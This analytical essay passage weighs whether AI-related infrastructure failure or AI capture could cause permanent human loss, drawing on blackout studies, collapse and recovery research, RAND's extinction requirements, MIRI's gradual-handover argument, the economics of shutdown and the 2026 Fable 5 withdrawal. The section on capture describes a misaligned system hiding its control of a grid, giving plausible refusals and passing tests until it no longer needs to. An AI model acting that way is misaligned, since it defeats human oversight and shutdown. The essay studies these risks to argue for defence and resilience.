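The best-known claim about a long blackout is that nine in ten Americans would be dead within a year. It came up in the 2008 hearing, when Roscoe Bartlett, a Republican congressman, summarised *One Second After*, a novel he had read before publication. In the story, an EMP attack shuts down the country's infrastructure, and the same share of the population is dead a year later. Bartlett asked Graham whether this was realistic.

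"We think that is in the correct range," Graham said. He added that no country of 300 million people had ever lost its infrastructure, and he reasoned from a time when Americans mostly provided their own food. He thought about 30 million people, or ten per cent of the population, could survive in a basically rural economy.

Other people connected with the commission gave different figures. According to Power Magazine, former CIA director James Woolsey told a Senate committee in 2015 that there were essentially two estimates of the death toll, two-thirds of the population or 90 per cent, and that the commission's 2008 report dealt with the question briefly. Another witness, Lowell Wood, told Congress that the commission expected tens of millions of deaths, "perhaps a great deal more", if the power stayed off for more than a year. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* quotes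 him comparing the result to the country in the 1880s.

The estimates range from tens of millions to 270 million and don't look like the output of a model. Graham's figure seems to come from an analogy with the past, and it changes a good deal with the decade chosen. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860 and 50 million in 1880, so Wood's comparison with 1880 would leave roughly 20 million more survivors than Graham's with 1860.

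The analogy with 1860 leaves out some factors that would raise the death toll and others that would lower it. Americans in 1860 had horses, hand tools and the skills to farm with them, and most Americans today don't. But modern farmers have better seed and far more cleared land, and the rest of the world would presumably send food after an attack on one country. Puerto Rico, where some homes waited almost eleven months for power, lost about one person in 1,000. It received enormous outside help, so its death toll can't refute the 90 per cent figure for a country without any, but it does show how much that figure depends on no help arriving.

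The main technical dispute is over how much equipment an EMP would destroy. In 2019, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which American utilities fund, concluded that one high-altitude explosion could black out a region but would probably not wreck large numbers of transformers or bring down the whole national grid. OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019) argues that EPRI chose optimistic assumptions. For example, EPRI assumed an explosion far above the altitude that would do the most damage to electronics, which lowered the peak strength of the first part of the pulse by about 65 per cent.

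This is a reasonable criticism of a study that was supposed to test the worst case, although a higher explosion reaches a larger area. But a stronger pulse wouldn't be enough to support the 90 per cent figure, which also requires that repairs take a year, that rationing fails and that help doesn't arrive. Graham himself told Congress that the country could fix its vulnerability at modest cost over a few years. His testimony is a serious warning from a well-qualified engineer, but the number of deaths in it is a guess.

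### The nine substations

In March 2014, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that saboteurs could black out the entire United States by destroying nine of its 55,000 substations on a hot summer day. Its source was an unpublished study by FERC, the federal energy regulator. The blackout might last "weeks, if not months", according to the extract in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *U.S. Risks National Blackout From Small-Scale Attack*.

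Senator Lisa Murkowski then asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) where each claim had come from. FERC described a study that consisted mainly of two internal slide presentations from early 2013. Experienced electrical engineers had used software to simulate how power would flow if important substations were lost. The newspaper reported that the nine substations were divided among the country's three separate grids, with four in the east, three in the west and two in Texas, and that different sets of nine gave similar results. Outsiders can't check the method and assumptions because FERC left them out of its public answers.

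The most alarming claim had a much weaker basis. The newspaper quoted a memo saying that the grid would be down "for at least 18 months, probably longer" if someone destroyed nine substations and a transformer manufacturer. In a table matching the newspaper's claims to documents, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) traced this one to a single internal email. Its author, Len Tao, was a lawyer who ran the agency's press and public relations. He had no expertise in engineering or grid security and hadn't seen the study when he wrote the email. FERC told Murkowski that Tao had told the newspaper the passage "simply parrots back" points that Jon Wellinghoff, FERC's chairman at the time, wanted to make at a White House meeting.

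Engineers had modelled how far a blackout might spread, but nobody had published any analysis showing that it would last 18 months. The modelled spread is plausible, since it fits what Hines and colleagues found when they removed the busiest nodes. But a model of power flows ends once the power fails, and it doesn't include repair crews, spare parts or emergency connections.

Officials mainly objected to the story's publication. FERC's acting chairwoman, Cheryl LaFleur, called it irresponsible (Courthouse News, *FERC Blasts WSJ for Reporting Blackout Risk*), and the Department of Energy's inspector general said the study should have been classified (Physics Today, *Tighter control of grid security information urged*, 2014). Neither complaint is a reason to think the simulations were wrong. If anything, the complaints suggest that officials thought the results would be useful to an attacker.

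In April 2013, gunmen disabled 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. Operators avoided even a local blackout by sending power around the site, according to WGBH's *Small-Scale Attacks Could Bring Down U.S. Power Grid, Report Says* (2014). But the gunmen attacked only one substation rather than nine, and rerouting becomes harder each time the grid loses another path.

### Farming without fuel or fertiliser

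However long an American blackout lasted, most of the world could still send help. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) estimated crop yields after a worldwide loss of electricity and industry, when no outside help would be available. They suggest that a nuclear conflict, a solar storm, an extreme pandemic or coordinated cyberattacks might cause such a loss, but they don't estimate how likely any of these is.

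Moersdorf and colleagues predicted how a shortage of industrial inputs would affect yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which together provide 57 per cent of the calories people eat. They combined global maps of where farmers grow these crops and how much they harvest with maps of fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery. They then fitted a statistical model of how yields vary with each input, allowing for soil and climate, and used it to make the predictions.

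In the first year, farmers ration their stocks of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides, and yields fall by 15 to 37 per cent, depending on the crop. Once those stocks run out, yields are 35 to 48 per cent below normal. Parts of Europe, the Americas and Asia could lose up to 75 per cent, while most African countries lose less because their farmers use fewer industrial inputs.

The model probably underestimates the losses. Moersdorf and colleagues acknowledge that they left out modern seed varieties for lack of good data. The method also compares places that have tractors with places that don't. Farmers who have never had tractors usually own draft animals and hand tools and know how to use them. A farmer in Iowa whose tractor runs out of diesel has none of these advantages, so the first harvests there could be much worse than the model suggests.

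Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with 90 per cent of people starving for lack of harvests. People directly eat roughly 55 of every 100 calories that farmers harvest, and the rest goes mainly to livestock and biofuel. A loss of 35 to 48 per cent would leave 52 to 65 calories. If people ate nearly all of that themselves, the world as a whole would have close to enough food, though very little meat and no margin for a bad season.

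But food would still have to be moved, often thousands of miles, from the farms with the biggest surpluses to the cities that depend on them, and ships, trains and lorries need fuel. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* estimates that lower yields alone would cut most countries' food imports by 25 to 50 per cent. If transport also failed, the losses would be larger, and the worst hunger would be in cities during the first weeks, before the harvest made any difference.

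Many emergency plans for feeding people wouldn't work in this situation. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) studies the reverse disaster, in which farming stops completely but infrastructure is undamaged. People could then make food industrially, such as by growing edible microbes on natural gas. Moersdorf and colleagues point out that most such emergency foods need working industry, so after a loss of infrastructure people would have to rely mainly on older ways of farming.

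A worldwide breakdown that lasted for years could therefore kill an enormous number of people, perhaps billions if transport failed as well. But the study assumes that electricity fails everywhere and stays off long enough to use up the stocks. Anyone making a chokepoint argument about AI has to explain why that would happen when the tractors, fertiliser plants and transformers would still be there.

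### Why a disaster is not yet a permanent loss

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that severe disruption and failure to recover are separate claims, and each needs its own argument. A high death toll doesn't by itself establish a lasting catastrophe, because a disaster that killed billions could leave survivors who rebuild within a few centuries. A much smaller disaster would be worse in the long run if it permanently destroyed the means of rebuilding.

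They express this with a simple formula:

P(permanent loss through a catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q)

Q is the probability that, after the catastrophe, people avoid extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of control. Two people might agree that there is a 4 per cent chance of a global outage lasting more than a year but disagree about Q. One thinks that humanity would almost certainly recover and sets Q at 0.99, while the other sets it at 0.5. Their estimates of the chance of permanent loss would then be 0.04 per cent and 2 per cent, which differ by a factor of 50.

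Better evidence about substations or transformers would change the first number but barely affect Q. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that a long collapse doesn't prove a permanent one, because a society that hasn't recovered by some date may still recover later. They provide a framework for arranging the argument, but they don't estimate either number or present new evidence about them.

### Would the survivors rebuild?

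In the 2020 essay *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?*, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez argued in detail that extinction was unlikely after each of three disasters. In the mildest, half the world's people die, but the infrastructure is intact and the climate doesn't change. In the second, 90 per cent die, infrastructure is heavily damaged and the climate changes severely. In the worst, 99.99 per cent die, which leaves about 800,000 people. She was less confident about this last case.

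She argues that even 800,000 survivors would be living in many different places, and that the species would die out only if every group failed. Survivors would inherit tools, buildings and stored food, which would give them time to learn how to farm. To rebuild, they would have books, domesticated crops and scrap metal that their ancestors lacked, and they would know that engines and vaccines are possible. A 90 per cent loss would leave about 800 million people, roughly the world's population in 1750, shortly before the Industrial Revolution.

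Stored food might help less after an outage than after a pandemic. If a disease quickly killed nine-tenths of the population, three and a half months of grain would last the survivors almost three years. In a long outage, many people would die because they had already eaten the food within reach. But if cities ran out of food because nobody could move it, there would still be grain in silos elsewhere, and people near those silos might be well supplied.

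Haydn Belfield, who has studied existential risk at the University of Cambridge, is more doubtful. In his 2023 chapter *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk*, he argues that a collapse could do permanent damage even if people survived it. They might not rebuild, or they might build a civilisation with much worse values or institutions than the one it replaced. Showing that humanity would avoid extinction is therefore not enough to justify Rodriguez's optimism.

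A society starting again might also have less energy available, because people have already burned much of the easily reached coal and oil that earlier industrialisation relied on. It might have to manage with wood, water power and whatever coal it could still dig by hand. This would probably slow recovery but might not prevent it, since survivors who knew about electricity could build small hydroelectric plants at a much earlier stage of development than their ancestors did.

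History doesn't settle the disagreement, because collapsed regions have usually had intact neighbours to help them rebuild. Rodriguez makes the stronger argument about survival, because humanity would die out only if a great many separate groups all failed. There is less reason to be confident of a full recovery, and even less to be confident that recovery is impossible. If an AI breakdown left most machines intact, survivors would start with far more resources than in her second or third case.

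### RAND's study of extinction

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RAND asked the narrower question of whether AI could kill literally everyone. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of three started with the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. They then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change. They considered only whether an AI system could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

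The team judged that even if an AI system launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. Vermeer says that even a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. But the team couldn't rule out an AI system causing extinction through disease or a drastic change to the climate, though either would be immensely difficult and couldn't happen by accident.

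An AI system would also need four capabilities, and the team concluded that it would fail without all of them:

1. It would have to acquire the objective of causing extinction.
2. It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat.
3. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed.
4. It would have to carry on without people to support it, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

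RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running without human support. A grid controller that fails by mistake has none of these, except perhaps control of some physical equipment. Running without human support would be especially difficult for a system that cuts off its own power. This gives us good reason to doubt that a breakdown alone would cause extinction.

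The study is less useful on the rest of the chokepoint argument. The team deliberately excluded any societal collapse that left survivors, however severe, and didn't include the loss of infrastructure among the three threats it examined. Its four requirements also come from reasoning about hypothetical cases, since nobody can test them. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI system that meets all four, perhaps without meaning to.

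The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning non-profit, thought RAND had overstated how hard it would be for AI to cause human extinction. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, argues that an AI system already in control of the world would have no need to hurry. Isolated communities can outlast a disaster that ends, but hiding is much less useful against a system that can keep looking for them for centuries.

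This is a fair point about what dispersal can achieve, but it assumes that the AI system has already taken control. The system would also have to maintain its own power stations and chip factories for all that time, which is RAND's fourth requirement. People would then have lost control of the future long before the last of them died, possibly without any blackout.

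## What if the system keeps running but people cannot take it back?

People might not notice that an AI system had captured a power grid, since the lights could stay on. If the system refused a request, it could give a plausible technical reason. A misaligned system might well prefer keeping the grid running to causing a blackout, because it needs electricity too.

Backups don't help when an AI takes control of a system and keeps it running, because nothing triggers them. A standby generator starts when the voltage drops, and a spare server takes over when the main one stops responding. In this case, the voltage stays normal and the main server keeps responding. Past outages aren't much of a guide either, because repair crews could still control the systems they were repairing.

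It is also hard to test for a capture in advance. Operators can test a generator by starting it, but if they ask an AI system for a small change and it complies, as it probably will, they learn only that it complies with small requests. The influence-seeking systems in Christiano's scenario would pass every such test until they no longer needed to. A better test is to take the system out of service for a day and run the grid without it. This won't reveal the system's aims, but it will show whether people can remove it, at least on a quiet day, and it will give the staff some of the practice that Bainbridge recommended.

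Capture can be more or less reversible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either "extremely costly" or "impossible". Only the impossible cases are lasting catastrophes, but an extremely costly case could become impossible if people keep putting off regaining control.

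### How people might hand over control

MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* describes how this could happen without an AI system seizing anything. (The essay gives its author's views, not necessarily those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.)

People give AI important jobs because it does them well. In 2016, Google used DeepMind's AI to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40 per cent. Savings like that soon become normal, and engineers start designing new systems on the assumption that AI will run them. Developers let models write and run code, and customers connect them to their tools and databases, although early safety researchers had debated how tightly developers would isolate their most powerful models. Most customers also want the best model they can afford, so the most capable models tend to spread furthest. MIRI concludes that if a system ever becomes powerful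 enough to threaten humanity, it will probably be one that already runs much of the economy.

Competition then drives out the people who supervise AI closely. Imagine two investment firms with equally good trading AI. One has a team that studies every recommendation before acting on it, and the other follows the recommendations without review. If the AI trades better than people, the second firm can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day and will earn far more. MIRI adds that some of a superintelligence's best plans would be beyond human understanding, as a grandmaster's moves are to a novice, so the careful firm might never get an explanation it could follow.

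Withdrawing AI does more harm as the systems improve. Suppose a hospital adopts AI and goes from saving 100 lives a week to saving 200. Saving 100 was acceptable before, but anyone who now proposes removing the AI is proposing 100 extra deaths a week. Each better system raises that number. The danger of continuing stays ambiguous, and there will always be a reasonable-sounding expert who thinks one more step is safe.

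Finally, a large shutdown requires agreement among people who don't trust one another. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off all electric power for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected to the cost and the danger, and President Hoover instead led a voluntary one-minute dimming of the lights. MIRI calls "we can just shut it down" a "fabricated option", because a shutdown is physically possible but nobody should expect it to happen.

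The Edison story is a weak comparison, as MIRI partly admits, because people will accept much more disruption to prevent a disaster than to honour an inventor. In the spring of 2020, governments closed large parts of their economies within weeks because of a threat that some people thought was exaggerated. But people were already dying of the disease, and a capture might not cause any visible deaths.

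### Which steps need a superintelligence?

MIRI's essay is about superintelligence throughout, whereas the chokepoint argument requires only fairly capable software. A system doesn't have to be superintelligent for people to adopt it or for it to become harder to stop using. The system that cooled Google's servers in 2016 was far from superintelligent, and companies keep decades-old payroll software, which has no aims at all, because it would be expensive to replace.

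MIRI's point about supervision is only partly right. Speed alone can push people out of trading. But a regional power grid usually has a single operator, so it can't lose customers to a less careful rival, and a regulator can require the operator to check what its software does.

Those who supervise AI closely might also win the competition. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, expects damaging AI accidents to become a normal part of business. Success then depends on the total benefit over many years, minus the losses from accidents. A firm or country that adopts AI later but manages the risks better could overtake one that started earlier.

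Some invented numbers show when this would work. Suppose a careful firm grows by 10 per cent a year and a careless one by 20 per cent. After ten years, the careful firm is 2.6 times its original size and the careless one is 6.2 times. If an accident halves the careless firm, it is still ahead at 3.1 times, but a second accident that halves it again puts it behind at about 1.5 times.

The careful firm wins if accidents are frequent and the firm that causes them pays for them. If customers or the public pay instead, carelessness is still profitable. Even if firms paid heavily for ordinary accidents, the market could still give them no reason to guard against a capture, because a capture might not cost anything until it was complete.

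MIRI's argument needs superintelligence only for the claim that AI systems could use the infrastructure they run to build their own power supplies and supply chains, beyond human supervision. A system that was capable but not superintelligent couldn't do that, and someone could still cut the power to its data centre. People would be stuck with it only if the losses from removing it were too great or they couldn't agree to remove it.

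People's dependence on the system might not be permanent. They could leave it running for five years while they trained crews and installed a replacement, and then switch. To prevent this, the system would have to detect the plan and defeat it, which takes much more ability than running a grid. The system could also stay in place because people never get around to replacing it, which requires no ability on its part.

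MIRI also makes a point against its own conclusion: modern AI makes software easier to change, because it can convert old data and help rebuild dependent systems. Replacing one AI system with another may therefore get easier even as doing without AI gets harder. This helps only if the available replacements don't share the same flaw.

### When is withdrawal worth the cost?

Suppose that withdrawing a system costs S, and that leaving it in place costs L if it is misaligned and nothing if it isn't. If p is the probability that it is misaligned, the expected cost of leaving it is p × L. Withdrawal pays if S is less than that, or in other words if

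p > S / L

The numbers in this example are made up to illustrate the formula. Let L be 100. If S, the loss from withdrawing the system, is 2, withdrawal is worthwhile once the probability of misalignment is above 2 per cent. If S is 30, the probability must be above 30 per cent. Engineers who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that their system was misaligned should remove it if S is 2 and keep it if S is 30, even if they were equally careful and had the same evidence in both cases.

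If the withdrawal has only a 50 per cent chance of working, and causes a loss of S either way, the thresholds double to 4 per cent and 60 per cent.

MIRI worries about timing. Suppose S starts at 2 and doubles every two years as people come to depend on the system, while p starts at 1 per cent and rises by 2 percentage points a year as evidence against the system builds up.

| Year | Probability of misalignment | Withdrawal pays above | Withdrawal pays above, if backups halve S |
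|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| 1 | 3% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| 4 | 9% | 8% | 4% |
| 5 | 11% | 11.3% | 5.7% |
| 6 | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 8 | 17% | 32% | 16% |
| 9 | 19% | 45% | 23% |

Withdrawal is worthwhile from year 1 to year 4 but no longer is by year 5, even though the evidence against the system is then stronger than ever. If backups and trained staff cut S in half, withdrawal is still worthwhile in year 8. With other numbers, it could stop being worthwhile much sooner or remain so indefinitely, and nobody has measured how quickly S is rising for any real service.

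Resilience therefore matters in a capture as well as in a breakdown, even though no backup starts automatically. A power company with 1,200 people who can run substations by hand could switch off its AI with much less disruption than a company with 600, and a company with none might not risk it.

A low S also makes false alarms tolerable, which matters because there would be many. If a government removed every system that had a 2 per cent chance of being misaligned, 49 out of 50 removals would turn out to be unnecessary. The government would have trouble defending that record unless each removal did very little harm.

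The formula also assumes that one decision-maker bears all the costs. A company might bear the whole S of 30 but only 20 of the 100 in losses, with the public bearing the rest. It would then lose money by withdrawing the system even if it were certain that the system was misaligned. Another problem is that people may disagree about L. Someone who sets L at, say, 10,000 because they think a permanent loss of human control would be far worse than 100 should withdraw a system at a 0.3 per cent chance of misalignment, even with S at 30. They would find the calculation easy but would still have to persuade everyone else.

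### Can resilience make a shutdown affordable?

Gruetzemacher, of Wichita State University, makes a similar case for resilience. In an extreme emergency, stopping an AI system might mean shutting down networks or electricity that people rely on to live. Leaders who expect a shutdown to kill many people will hesitate to order one, perhaps for too long. They are more likely to act if they know the country could feed people and keep medicines available in the meantime. His priorities are food, pharmaceutical supply chains and redundant power infrastructure.

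He also wants fewer cases in which people cannot regain control. For example, every large power station and grid could keep a physical shutdown control that people operate and that no cyberattack can bypass. Two people would then have to authorise any restart in person. The idea is that engineers don't have to outwit a superintelligence if they can rely on physical and mathematical limits that it can't get around. In the formula, food stocks lower S, and a physical switch raises the chance that a withdrawal works.

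Gruetzemacher thinks these preparations might also deter a misaligned system. They would make the threat of a shutdown credible, because a country can't credibly threaten a shutdown if it would starve during one. A system considering a takeover would have to allow for that threat, which would make its plans more complicated and less certain to succeed.

Preparation would quite plausibly make leaders more willing to act, although nobody has tested this for an AI emergency. The argument about deterrence is weaker. A deterred system is still misaligned, and it could wait for years until budgets were cut and the food stocks had run down. Deterrence would give people time, which is useful only if they use it to find out what the system is aiming at or to build a replacement. Deterrence also wouldn't work on a system that had got out of control by accident, because such a system isn't weighing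 the risks of a takeover.

Preparation could also encourage people to take bigger risks. A company that knows it can remove its AI cheaply may feel safe giving it more work, and S would then rise again.

Gruetzemacher argues that resilience is politically easier to achieve than a slowdown in AI development, because governments can start on it immediately. He also says that no state has acted on the research into feeding people after a global catastrophe, and that it isn't clear whether existing government plans would cope with a national loss of infrastructure. Most of this resilience, like the policies Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, doesn't exist yet.

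### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

Companies and governments withdrew several AI models in 2026, which gives some idea of how disruptive withdrawal can be. The most abrupt case was Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or its sister model, Mythos 5.

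Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and the model stopped replying at 9:59 p.m. The withdrawal took less than five hours. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

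Users didn't lose much. The model was three days old, and the research firm Forrester thought the direct losses were limited because businesses hadn't had time to build it into their work. All of Anthropic's other models still worked, and the error message Willison received told him to use one of them, Opus 4.8. Some companies were angry anyway. Ashish Tandon, who runs Indusface, said that teams had lost access overnight "with no warning and no recourse", as reported in Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*.

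*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a personal website, includes Forrester's view and also tried to measure how quickly users switched. It used data from OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. The data measure traffic in tokens, which are short pieces of text.

| Week in June 2026 | Total traffic (trillion tokens) | Anthropic's share | Share of GLM, from the Chinese company Z.ai |
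|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 | 19.1% | 0% |
| 9–15 | 29 | 20.7% | 0% |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 4.7% |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 6.7% |

The article concludes that GLM took most of the share that Anthropic lost. But the daily figures suggest that the ban wasn't the main reason for GLM's growth. GLM had less traffic than usual in the three days after Fable 5 disappeared. Its traffic jumped on 16 June, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 at a tenth of Fable 5's price. The zeros in the table also seem to leave out the older GLM-5.1, which already had 1 to 2 per cent of the traffic. Anthropic's traffic fell by only about 5 per cent between the week of the ban and the last week of June, so most people who lost Fable 5 may have moved to another Anthropic model.

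The daily figures show that some developers can switch models within days. Traffic to GLM-5.1 rose from 50 billion tokens on Monday 15 June to 345 billion on Wednesday. By Friday it had fallen to 67 billion, while GLM-5.2 handled 265 billion. The article couldn't establish whether developers made these changes themselves or their software chose the models automatically.

OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than almost anyone, since the service exists for that purpose. Control room operators would have to test a new system first, possibly for months. One analyst expected that even developers would send some of their work to GLM-5.2 but not replace their existing models with it overnight.

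The withdrawal of Fable 5 is still evidence against MIRI's prediction of gridlock. In one evening, the US government removed a product that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The reason was a weakness that Anthropic considered minor and said was also present in other companies' models. If Anthropic was right, this was the kind of false alarm that a low threshold produces, and society got through it easily.

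But S was about as low as it could be. Nobody had built a hospital or a power grid around a model that was three days old, and the model did not resist. The episode shows that a government can act quickly when withdrawal is easy, which is compatible with MIRI's claim that it won't act once withdrawal is difficult.

Users also became attached to the model quickly. Anthropic planned to charge subscribers extra for Fable 5 from 8 July, a week after its return. People complained online, and the company gave subscribers until 12 July, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). The stakes were trivial, but complaints had delayed a partial withdrawal within a month of the model's launch.

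### Who can order a withdrawal?

AI companies regularly withdraw their own products. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date*. Some users have called this painful and threatened to cancel their subscriptions. OpenAI says it generally retires models that are two generations old to free computing power for newer ones. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists many more models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan to retire by April 2027.

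This is good evidence that people do sometimes give up software they rely on, but companies retire these models because they have something newer to offer. From 1 December, Google will automatically send requests for two of its old models to newer ones, so a customer who wasn't paying attention might not notice the change. The retirements show that replacing one AI model with another is easy and routine, but they provide almost no evidence about how hard it would be to go back to working without AI, which people might have to do if they no longer trusted the replacements.

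Several groups have the authority to withdraw a system. A developer can switch off any model that runs on its own computers. A customer can stop buying. In February 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over safeguards, which barred the Defense Department and its partners from using the company's products. Governments can also order a developer to act, as the United States did in June. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes that order as an escalation in the use of export controls.

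Export controls are a strange way to remove a dangerous system, though. The order applied only to foreign nationals, and Americans lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. A company with better identity checks could have obeyed the order and left the same model running an American power grid. Anthropic has said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law. Such a process would be more useful against a misaligned system if it covered models already in use and established in advance who would keep essential services running.

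Legal authority also has to lead to action. In June, the government gave an order, the company obeyed it, and the servers stopped serving the model. In a capture, people try to stop the servers and fail, or nobody dares to try.

Countries that rent AI from abroad worry instead that a foreign government could withdraw a system they want to keep. Tandon advised companies to treat models as interchangeable, and pointed out that no government can revoke an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. That protects well against losing a supplier. But if such a model turned out to be misaligned, its developer couldn't switch it off either, and every operator would have to find and remove its own copy. A power company that keeps a downloaded model as a backup is therefore safer from a breakdown, but no one else could withdraw the model if the company's own staff couldn't.
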